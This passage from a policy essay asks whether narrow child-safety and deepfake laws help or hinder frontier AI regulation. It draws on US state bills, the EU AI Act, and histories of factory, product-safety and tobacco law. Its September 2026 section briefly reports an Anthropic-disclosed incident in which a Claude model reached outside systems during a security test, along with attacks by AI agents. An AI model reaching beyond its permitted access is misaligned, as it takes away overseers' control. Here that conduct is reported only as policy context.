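| Utah | No final vote | No final vote |
| Tennessee | Passed the House 94–0 in April, then died | Cut before the House vote |
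| Nebraska | Kept in the amended bill | Cut |
| Illinois | Left out of the bill that passed | Passed separately as SB 315 |
| Connecticut | Enacted | Enacted in a reduced form |

Connecticut's SB 5 is the American example of successful bundling, with some qualifications. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls the 67-page law "a set of separate AI bills linked together", covering companion chatbots, hiring software and frontier developers, among other subjects. Duball and White, in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, describe it as a compromise with Governor Ned Lamont after three years of debate and a veto threat against an earlier bill. Its frontier provisions are thin. Morrison Foerster (2026) summarises them as requiring frontier developers to respect whistleblower protections and large ones to set up internal channels for reporting risks. Frontier rules may be easiest to pass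 in a package when they contain little to oppose.

Writing for the trade group NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Letter of Opposition* that Tennessee's bill would violate the First Amendment by making companies publish safety plans, because such plans express a company's judgment rather than plain facts. She added that the frontier duties fell "well outside any child safety exception" in President Trump's executive order, so putting them in the same bill as child protections would not shield them from a federal lawsuit.

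HB 286 had a severability clause, which might have saved the child protection plan if a court had struck down the public safety plan. But NetChoice's free-speech argument applies to both plans. If a court accepted that argument against one, the other would be in danger even in a separate statute. Splitting bills like these would do little to reduce the legal risk, because most of it comes from using the same method for both purposes.

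### The charge that children were a cover

The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an openly partisan article, accused HB 286's supporters of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states. It called the bill's child-safety framing "mere window dressing" for duties copied from California. It also reported that Encode had given Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill. It linked both advocacy groups to donors in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. The accusation about using children is a harsher version of Ball's remark that some campaigners treat child safety as an entry point.

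The bill's frontier AI provisions were hardly hidden. Its opening description refers to transparency and whistleblower protections for "frontier artificial intelligence models" and doesn't mention children. The public safety plan comes before the child protection plan and has ten required elements, compared with seven. The press release that launched the bill named both groups and said the bill concerned risks "to children and to public safety". In Deseret News, supporters argued openly for the child protections and for preparing for AI that escapes human control.

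The critics have a better case about how Fiefia promoted the bill. Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* that Fiefia presented it to the committee by telling the story of Adam Raine, and KUER called it an "AI child safety bill". Someone who heard only the speeches might not have realised that much of the text concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But Schultz plainly did, since that was his objection to the bill.

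Campaign donations and funding networks can show who wanted a bill, but they don't show that its supporters were insincere about the child-safety half. Parents whose children had died wrote to Utah's leaders to ask them to revive HB 286, which they called the "bare minimum". Encode had already campaigned for a federal law on deepfake pornography. In Tennessee, an analyst from the Secure AI Project was still defending the bill after the White House's amendments, when it still covered catastrophic risk, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. The analyst's support is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if only chatbot rules were left by then, as Yager said.

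Combining child safety and frontier AI rules in one bill invites the accusation, fair or not, that child safety is being used to win support for the frontier rules. A frontier bill that never mentions children avoids this accusation.

### California's separate bills

California took the opposite approach in 2025 and passed separate laws, with Newsom signing SB 53 and then SB 243 two weeks later. SB 53's findings don't mention children, so critics had no grounds to accuse its sponsors of what Fiefia was accused of.

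The main advantage of separate bills was that a dispute over one couldn't block the others. Newsom could veto the chatbot restrictions in AB 1064 and still sign SB 53, the frontier law. California's governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must otherwise accept or reject it as a whole. If the legislature had combined the two bills, Newsom would have had to accept the chatbot restrictions or lose the frontier law. A successful federal lawsuit against SB 53 would also leave SB 243 in force, because they are separate statutes.

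By passing separate laws, California mostly lost coordination. Frontier incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services and crisis referrals to the Office of Suicide Prevention, so no office receives both. The stronger child protections were also delayed until SB 1119, a year later. But the frontier law wasn't delayed with them, and it passed without being tied to a popular bill, which suggests that bundling isn't always necessary.

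### Europe's one big statute

The EU's AI Act has covered both present harms and catastrophic risk since 2024. The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI systems by how dangerous their uses were. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. ChatGPT had appeared during the negotiations, and legislators could add the new rules to the existing bill. This is a point in favour of a single statute, because a separate frontier law would have had to start from scratch.

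A broad statute also gives legislators more to bargain over when they reopen it, as they did in 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for most listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the deadline for watermarking AI-generated content also moved, from August to December 2026.

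The same regulation banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Unlike the Take It Down Act, it prohibits the tools themselves.

The delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the EU AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also expanded the office's role in enforcement.

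The EU institutions said the package would help companies while keeping the AI Act's main provisions, and would also ban nudification tools. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* described it more bluntly as extra months for industry and a ban for victims. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* she still criticized the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only given itself more time.

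The popular ban on one harm may well have made it easier to defend postponing broader duties, as the substitute claim predicts. But Taylor Wessing attributes the package to late technical standards, unclear governance and high compliance costs, all of which legislators would have faced without the ban. The postponed duties were also not the frontier ones, and frontier regulation in Europe carried on.

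### One framework, or the law on offer

The best policy argument for covering present harms and catastrophic risk in one statute comes from Miles Brundage, who prefers a single federal framework and fears a patchwork of laws. Stokel-Walker adds that a patchwork could impose conflicting demands on companies and still leave gaps. HB 286 shows what a joint framework could look like, since developers would have used much the same process for both kinds of risk.

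Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more concerned with what legislatures will pass. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) defended New York's RAISE Act against writers, including Ball, who agreed that catastrophic risk needed regulation but opposed the bills addressing it. He accepted that their criticisms were often right. The bills used vague terms and relied on state officials with limited resources, but so does almost any law. He thinks it makes sense to reject a decent bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to think a legislature will offer it.

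Salib also answered the worry about a patchwork of state laws. No state had a law on catastrophic AI risk when he wrote in June 2025, so the first one would have nothing to conflict with. Other states could later copy it, and Congress could override state laws if they began to clash. Waiting was also risky, because language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in only about four years.

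Events have mostly supported him. Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law, and California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have settled on similar definitions of a frontier developer. The patchwork Brundage describes is easier to find in child safety law, where New York and California started with different tests for what counts as a companion chatbot and both have since rewritten their rules.

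Salib was arguing against holding out for a federal law, not against bundling, and his reasoning doesn't always favour separate bills. It would have favoured supporting SB 315 in Illinois even though the child protections had gone, and taking the package in Connecticut because the whistleblower protections were the frontier rules on offer. His argument is weakest where accepting a modest law makes a stronger one harder to win, which could happen if AI companies use SB 53 to resist the nonprofits' lawsuit in San Francisco.

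## Which laws came first, and who sponsored them

If narrow laws make frontier laws easier or harder to pass, states with narrow laws should have a different record on frontier laws from states without them. The order of events within a state, and the careers of the legislators who wrote the bills, might also show whether one kind of law leads to the other.

### Counting the states

By late July 2026, 48 states had laws on pornographic deepfakes, up from 45 a year earlier (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Chatbot laws are harder to count because trackers define them differently. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* says 12 states regulate companion chatbots but names only 11.

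Gluck and Fryc list all eleven of MultiState's states plus four more. Three of the four have other kinds of chatbot law, such as Utah's on mental-health chatbots. The fourth is Hawaii, whose governor had not yet signed a bill when MultiState counted.

| Kind of law | States | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 48 | July 2026 |
| Any chatbot law | 15 | Mid-2026 |
| Companion chatbots | 12 | Mid-2026 |
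| Frontier AI | 3, or 4 with Connecticut's thin provisions | October 2026 |

California, New York and Illinois each passed a deepfake law before a frontier law, but this is weak evidence that one leads to the other, because 48 states have deepfake laws. If three states were picked at random, there would be an 88% chance that all three had one. It is just as hard to test this way whether deepfake laws replace frontier laws, because only two states lack a deepfake law.

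Chatbot laws are a little more informative. Two of the 15 states that have them also have a frontier law (13%), compared with one of the other 35 (3%). If the two kinds of law were unrelated, at least two of the three frontier states would still have chatbot laws about 21% of the time. Adding Connecticut lowers that to about 8%, but Connecticut passed both kinds of rule in one statute, so neither came first. California and New York, the two states with both laws, also have large legislatures that pass a lot of technology law of every kind. Illinois passed a frontier law but is on neither list of chatbot laws.

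Deepfake laws are common partly because legislators propose so many. MultiState tracked 320 deepfake bills in 2025 and only a dozen AI safety bills, across nine states. Biometric Update attributes the spread of sexual-deepfake laws to a political consensus that the abuse is widespread and that legislators can address it. So most states lack a frontier law because hardly anyone has tried to pass one, and there is no sign that a deepfake law stopped legislators from trying.

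If deepfake laws lead to frontier laws after a long delay, the states that adopted them first should be more likely to have frontier laws by now. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, found that California, Texas and Virginia were the first to enact deepfake laws, in 2019. Seven years later, only California of the three has a frontier law. But states enacted 87% of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later, according to Ryan, so it is too early to rule out a slow effect in the other states.

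### California and New York

In 2019 California passed one law letting people sue over sexual deepfakes and another restricting deceptive videos of candidates before elections. Over the next five years the state added a design code for children's online services and more deepfake laws. SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, reached Governor Newsom in 2024.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's frontier AI bill, on 29 September 2024. The same day, he signed bills that extended the state's law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. His office also pointed to 17 AI bills he had signed in the past month, on subjects including deepfakes and children. This looks like the credit effect, in which a politician uses narrow laws to make up for rejecting a broad one.

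However, Newsom also announced that day that he had signed SB 896, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024). So he offered a milder measure on catastrophic risk as well as the narrow laws. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it regulated models by size and cost, had nothing to do with children.

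Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after that veto (LexisNexis, *CA's New AI Safety Law & More*, 2025) and SB 243 two weeks later. The gap between the signatures means very little, because the legislature had passed both bills in the same week of September. It passed SB 243 slightly earlier, so which law came first depends on whether we count the legislature's vote or the governor's signature.

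New York passed its first companion chatbot law before its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The state let people sue over sexual deepfakes in 2020 and restricted addictive social media feeds for children in 2024. The chatbot law was part of the budget that Hochul signed in May 2025. The legislature passed the RAISE Act the next month, and Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). A second, broader chatbot law followed in October 2026.

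Neither state's chatbot law was in force when the state wrote its frontier law, so regulators couldn't have gained experience from it and auditors couldn't have built a business on it. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, five months after legislators had voted for RAISE. California's took effect in January 2026, after SB 53 had become law. The older deepfake laws had been in force for years, but they gave officials no practice in examining how a company develops a model.

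The chatbot laws didn't prevent frontier laws either. They could have weakened the frontier laws, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached Newsom. New York removed a similar requirement from RAISE after fierce opposition.

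The clearest influence on each frontier law was another frontier law. MultiState predicted in October 2025 that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would give Hochul political cover to sign RAISE. She signed it that December, after winning changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, and Capitol News Illinois describes it as modelled on the other two. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law's annual independent audit goes significantly further than California's or New York's law. Here a modest law led to a stronger one, but all three were about frontier AI.

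### Britain and Australia

Britain has passed one narrow law after another. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent. A 2025 data law made it a crime to create one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 banned AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Over three years, the law extended from people who share images to people who make them, and then to people who supply the tools. Each step came closer to regulating AI developers but addressed the same kind of harm.

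Britain has not passed a broad AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the government promised to seek suitable legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant more delay.

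On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. But he wants international principles before a dedicated British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill.

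Australia came closer to a broad AI law but dropped the proposal. Its law against sharing sexual deepfakes took effect in September 2024. That same month, the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Parliament then set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. In December 2025, the government set the guardrails aside in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing law.

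The timing in Britain and Australia fits the claim that narrow laws replace broad ones, since each country kept adding narrow rules while its broad law stalled. The reasons officials gave fit it less well. Britain was worried about its relations with Washington. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, had recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had checked existing law for gaps.

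The Australian argument is still a kind of substitution, because it treats existing laws as a reason not to pass a new one. But those laws included consumer protection, privacy and copyright laws, so the government could have made the same argument even if Australia had never passed a deepfake law.

California, New York, Britain and Australia all passed narrow laws, including on deepfakes, but only California and New York then passed frontier AI laws. Having regulated deepfakes therefore doesn't explain why some of these places went on to regulate frontier AI and others didn't.

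### Who wrote the bills

Laws might also be linked through the people who write them. A senator who starts with children's online safety may hire staff who understand AI, get to know researchers and move on to frontier models. If this is common, legislators should tend to sponsor children's safety bills before frontier AI bills. Legislators who are simply interested in technology could start with either.

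| Legislator | Children's online safety | General or frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | EARN IT Act, 2020; KOSA, 2022; GUARD Act, October 2025 | Licensing framework, 2023; evaluation bill, September 2025 |
| Sen. Josh Hawley | EARN IT Act, 2020; GUARD Act, October 2025 | Licensing framework, 2023; evaluation bill, September 2025 |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, California | AB 1064, 2025; SB 1119, 2026 | Bill on biased automated decisions, 2023; AB 1405, 2025 |
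| Buffy Wicks, California | Design code, 2022; AB 1043, 2025; SB 1119, 2026 | Bill on labelling AI-generated media, 2024 |
| Steve Padilla, California | SB 243, 2025; SB 1119, 2026 | Bill on standards for state AI contracts, 2024 |
| Jerry McNerney, California | Not an author of SB 243, AB 1064 or SB 1119 | AI in Government Act, in Congress; SB 813, 2025 |
| Andrew Gounardes, New York | Social media feeds law, 2024; chatbot toy bill, 2026 | RAISE Act, 2025 |

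Blumenthal and Hawley worked on children's online safety before they turned to advanced AI. They co-sponsored the EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill meant to make platforms do more about child sexual abuse material. In September 2023, after holding hearings on AI, they proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. A month later they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

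So they worked on child safety before frontier AI, but made their frontier proposals before introducing their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act. The GUARD Act can't have led them to the evaluation bill, which they had already introduced. When they pressed for a vote on the evaluation bill a year later, they cited rogue agents, Solender reported.

In California, Bauer-Kahan and Senator Steve Padilla wrote general AI bills before their chatbot bills. Wicks did the reverse, moving from a children's design code in 2022 to AI labelling in 2024. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, lists all three as joint authors of SB 1119, which passed the Assembly 64–4. Senator Scott Wiener, rather than any of the three, wrote the frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53. Wicks's main link to frontier law is that she chaired the Appropriations Committee when it passed SB 1047, with amendments, in August 2024.

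Senator Jerry McNerney's record has the least to do with children. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, presented SB 813 as a way to set general AI safety standards. Bauer-Kahan became involved later, when she and McNerney agreed to amend SB 813 and her auditor bill, AB 1405, so that they would work together. She had introduced AB 1405 in the same month as AB 1064, which makes her a good example of a legislator who was already interested in AI and produced both kinds of bill.

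Gounardes is the best example for the stepping-stone claim. He sponsored New York's 2024 law on children's social media feeds and then, in 2025, the Senate version of the RAISE Act. He has since returned to child safety, and Gluck and Fryc list him as lead sponsor of a bill on chatbots in toys that passed the legislature in 2026. Alex Bores sponsored RAISE in the Assembly, so the bill might well have existed without Gounardes.

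These careers fit a general interest in technology better than a progression from child safety to frontier AI. The sample is also biased, because these people are known for writing important bills. The table leaves out legislators who sponsored one deepfake bill and never worked on AI again, and there must be many of them. If each of the 320 deepfake bills MultiState tracked in 2025 had a different lead sponsor, at most 12 of those sponsors, or under 4%, could also have led an AI safety bill that year.

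### The alarm of September 2026

Early that month Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its Claude models had reached outside systems during a security test. Lau and colleagues describe further disclosures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over the following weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

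Newsom's order of 18 September did not concern children. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes it to public alarm about catastrophic harm after the agents' attacks and the resignation. Newsom asked officials how to require outside evaluation of models, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for emergencies and reports on a wider range of incidents.

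The kill switch shows how much the alarm changed. It was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one, and concluded that the idea had lost support. Three months later, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was asking for a kill switch. No child-safety law passed in between explains the change.

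Newsom had also signed 13 bills on children and technology on 10 September, eight days before the order. If narrow laws reliably satisfy the demand for action, he might have been expected to stop there. He went further, although the alarm may have been strong enough to hide a smaller reduction in that demand.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent testing should cover training and development as well as release. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. They are much stronger than SB 53 but are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and legislature will decide what to do with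 them.

The same order directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405's register will include the auditors who check chatbots under SB 1119. Without the order, the bill's independence rules might have come too late for those auditors' first audits. If the register opens early, alarm about frontier AI will have improved child-safety auditing, the reverse of the stepping-stone claim.

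California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier laws by July, so the September alarm can't explain all frontier regulation. SB 813 had passed the Senate 31–7 in January, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced the bill's final passage at the end of August, before Coxon resigned, in *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom signed it on 9 September, as the resignation was making news, and McNerney's statement that day referred to what "we learned" about AI's dangers "just this week". The alarm may have made the bill easier to sign, but the legislature had already passed it.

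It did less in Congress. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey in which members of both parties said nothing would advance. Senator Mark Warner told the AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." September looked like such a moment, but the Senate talks still stalled, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

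On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that it commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and covers most of the leading American developers, which makes it similar to the arrangement that most reduced demand for regulation in Malhotra's experiments. If something reduced the pressure on Congress that month, this promise about frontier AI is a more likely cause than any law about children.

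## Child-protection laws that widened and those that did not

The oldest American laws on sexual deepfakes date from 2019, so nobody can yet know what they will lead to over several decades. Earlier laws that protected children from factory owners, dangerous products, cigarettes and websites are old enough to compare. Some grew into general laws that also protected adults, and others stayed narrow.

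### British factories

In 1802 Parliament passed a law to protect apprentices in cotton and woollen mills, many of them orphans or poor children whom parishes had sent away to work. It limited their working day to 12 hours. According to The Peel Web, a history site, the law left enforcement to local magistrates, who were to appoint visitors to the mills, but few of these visitors went often. More and more children also fell outside the law, because the new steam-powered mills in towns hired children who lived with their parents and weren't apprentices.

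In 1819 Parliament extended protection to all children in cotton mills and barred those under nine, but it again relied on magistrates for enforcement. The *1833 Factories Act* was the first to pay people to enforce the rules. It covered most textile mills, limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and created four inspectors for several thousand mills. The inspectors could enter mills, make regulations and, acting as magistrates, punish offenders. In its history of the Act, UK Parliament credits the inspectorate with making the law important.

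The 1833 Act was also partly a substitute for a broader law. Lord Ashley had proposed a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18. Campaigners hoped this would shorten the day for adults too, since a mill could hardly run without the children who tied broken threads. Parliament rejected the proposal and let owners use children in two shifts so that the adults could keep working. It did not pass a ten-hour law for women and teenagers until 1847.

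Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* describes inspectors' complaints that they couldn't check children's ages. Doctors issued age certificates, but England had no national register of births until 1837, and children under nine still got into the mills. Inspectors also saw the injuries machines caused, and in 1841 they reported to the government on whether legislation could reduce accidents. In 1844 Parliament passed an Act that made owners fence dangerous machinery and limited women's hours. The fencing protected men as well as children, so a law about children's work had begun to protect everyone in the mill.

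In 1855 factory owners formed an association to resist the rules on fencing machinery. The next year Parliament gave in and, for much of the machinery, required fencing only where women and children might touch it, so men lost some of the protection they had gained.

Coverage then grew one industry at a time. In the 1860s, a royal commission on child labour reported on trades outside textiles, and Parliament extended the rules to potteries and match factories in 1864 and to most other large factories in 1867. The *1878 Factory and Workshop Act* combined the rules in one statute, though it exempted some domestic workshops. Parliament did not impose a general duty to protect every worker until the 1974 Act on which Woods and Perrin modelled their duty of care for social media.

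### MacDonagh's model

The historian Oliver MacDonagh, in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, proposed a general explanation for this kind of growth in 1958. He had studied the laws that protected emigrants on overcrowded ships, and thought many Victorian reforms followed the same five stages:

1. Someone exposes an abuse that the public finds intolerable, and Parliament bans it, usually after the affected businesses have weakened the bill.
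2. The ban fails because nobody enforces it, so Parliament appoints officers.
3. The officers discover gaps in the law and press for new legislation and a central department.
4. They stop expecting one more Act to end the problem, and come to see regulation as permanent work.
5. They gain discretion to make rules and try out new methods.

This is the best-developed version of the stepping-stone claim because it identifies who pushes for wider laws and why. An inspector who can't tell an eight-year-old from a ten-year-old has a practical reason to ask for better age records, so laws can widen without anyone following an overall plan.

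Factory law fits the first three stages well but the last one badly, because the inspectors began with wide discretion and then lost it. The *Factories Act 1844* took away their power to make regulations and act as magistrates, even as Parliament gave them more to enforce.

Other historians objected that MacDonagh had left out people's ideas. Parris's reply, *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1960), argued that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers had shaped the new form of government. Jenifer Hart went further and, according to Gowan's *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, accused MacDonagh and others of attributing reform to "blind forces" when Benthamites had consciously planned much of it. Edwin Chadwick, Bentham's former secretary, helped write the report that proposed the inspectors and led to the 1833 Act.

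If MacDonagh is right, a chatbot law with a capable enforcer should by itself produce demands for more law, whereas Hart's view implies that someone has to want the broader law from the start and use the narrow one to get there. The factory evidence partly supports both views, because Benthamites designed the inspectorate but accidents in the mills gave inspectors a reason to ask for fences around machinery.

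The economist Howard Marvel offered a less flattering explanation for the 1833 Act in 1977. He argued that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from it because it hurt rivals with water-powered mills, who ran long hours to catch up after dry spells. *Factory Acts*, a university wiki article, reports that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act. Some of that fall may be due to children lying about their age or to new machines that needed fewer children.

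### Refrigerators, toys and then almost everything

American product-safety law also began with statutes that each addressed a single danger, several of them to children. In the 1950s, children suffocated while playing in abandoned refrigerators because the doors latched from outside. In 1956 Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which required doors that a trapped child could push open.

Kelman (1974), in *Regulation by the numbers*, dates the first of these product-specific laws to 1953 and most of the rest to the late 1960s. They gave agencies power over flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys. Congress passed a toy safety law in 1969 and a law on child-resistant packaging for poisons in 1970. Federal safety laws then covered dangerous toys and drain cleaner, but no agency had authority to set a safety standard for a lawn mower that could cut off a foot.

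In 1967 Congress created a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to study the whole field. The commission held 22 days of hearings, at which trade associations and testing companies defended voluntary standards. EBSCO's *Nixon Signs Law to Protect Consumer Safety* explains that those standards were weak because an industry had no legal power to enforce them against its own members.

In its final report in 1970, the commission criticised federal law as a set of isolated acts, each aimed at one hazard in a small group of products. Senator Frank Moss, summarising the report's figures at a U.S. Senate hearing, said consumer products were involved in incidents that injured 20 million people a year, about one American in ten, and killed 30,000. The commission wanted a single act and an independent agency to enforce it. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972, 16 years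 after the refrigerator law.

Moss also said he had worked closely with the commission on the 1969 toy law. So the commission helped pass a narrow law while preparing the case for a general one, and evidently neither the commission nor Congress thought the toy law was enough. Of the five cases, this one most clearly supports the stepping-stone claim. The gaps between narrow laws became an argument for replacing them, much as Brundage now argues against a patchwork of AI laws.

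But the broad 1972 Act did less than its supporters had hoped. The new Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible for more than 10,000 kinds of product, and by June 1977, four years after it opened, it had issued only three safety standards under the Act. In 1981 Congress told the commission to rely on voluntary industry standards where they were good enough. The Act also left out tobacco, which killed far more people than all the covered products combined.

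### Tobacco

In 1965, after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, Congress required a warning on every cigarette packet. This was the first federal health law on cigarettes, and it was not about children. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue that the companies gained more than they lost. In return for the warnings, Congress barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. The warnings also helped in court, where the companies could argue that smokers knew the risk. All three writers oppose the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against it, but the bar on state advertising rules is a matter of record.

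In 1992 Congress made some federal health grants conditional on states banning tobacco sales to under-18s and enforcing the ban. By then the tobacco companies had their own youth anti-smoking programmes. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes a study by Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz of nearly 500 internal industry documents released through lawsuits. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. In 1991 Philip Morris planned to judge its youth initiatives partly by whether they led to a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed" against its sales and marketing. The researchers found no sign that any company had tested whether the programmes reduced smoking.

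This written evidence shows that an industry can support child protection to avoid regulation. Nobody has yet produced similar evidence about AI companies and child-safety laws.

*The “We Card” Program* (Apollonio and Malone, 2010) describes a programme the Tobacco Institute created in 1995 to train shops to check young customers' ages. The industry spent more than $20 million on We Card in about its first two years. Its organisers counted training kits, billboards and endorsements. By 1998, nine governors and five attorneys general supported the programme, and the organisers claimed the backing of 18 state agencies. Some shops caught selling to minors used their We Card materials as a defence. The organisers also sent materials to congressional hearings to discourage new restrictions.

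The 1992 law helped We Card win these allies because it required states to enforce their bans on sales to minors, and the industry promoted We Card as a way to do so. Many of the officials who joined did not support the industry. Apollonio and Malone include Richard Blumenthal among the officials involved. He was then attorney general of Connecticut and also sued the tobacco companies, and he is now a sponsor of KOSA.

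It is harder to show that the strategy worked. The 1992 law passed while the companies were running youth programmes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed much stronger rules in the year We Card began.

### A children's rule that reached for the whole industry

The FDA had always said it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it reversed that position, reasoning that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. It now claimed authority over the whole product but used it only to protect young people. The FDA's *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (1996) banned sales to under-18s, free samples and most vending machines, and restricted advertising that might appeal to teenagers.

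Youth smoking was central to the FDA's case. The agency found that 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before turning 18, so a rule that kept children from starting could eventually prevent most adult smoking without banning adults from smoking.

The companies sued and won. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress had never given the FDA this power. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion gives two main reasons. The first is that the FDA may allow a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its purpose. No cigarette could pass that test, so the FDA would have had to ban them all, which Congress plainly did not want.

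The other part matters more for AI. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, including those that required warning labels and set the condition on sales to minors. O'Connor concluded that together they formed "a distinct regulatory scheme" with no role for the FDA. The Court also relied on the FDA's repeated statements that it lacked the power to regulate tobacco and on Congress's rejection of bills to grant it. But the narrow laws helped defeat the FDA's broad claim of authority in a case decided by a single vote. If Congress passed several laws on particular AI harms and an agency later claimed authority over frontier models under an old statute, AI companies could make the same argument.

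Congress took nine more years to give the FDA the power it had claimed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*, the bill failed in three successive Congresses before it passed in June 2009. The new Act required the FDA to reissue its 1996 youth rule with some changes, and the rule took effect in 2010. The Act also gave the FDA the power to change what goes into cigarettes that adults smoke. In this case the narrow rule helped lead to a broad law, but only after the rule had failed in court.

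Philip Morris supported the bill. Glantz and colleagues say it expected to benefit as the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve companies' market rankings. It also wanted to repair its reputation. Its own research, quoted by UCSF (2005), found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. As part of the bargain, the Act doesn't let the FDA ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. States regained the power to restrict advertising, which they had lost in 1965, but can no longer set their own product standards.

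The ban on smoking on aeroplanes, by contrast, widened in steps. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, on flights of up to six hours in 1989, and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Each law mostly changed a number in the previous one, and the industry opposed them all. Flight attendants had a strong reason to keep asking for wider bans because they breathed the smoke at work.

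### Children's privacy online

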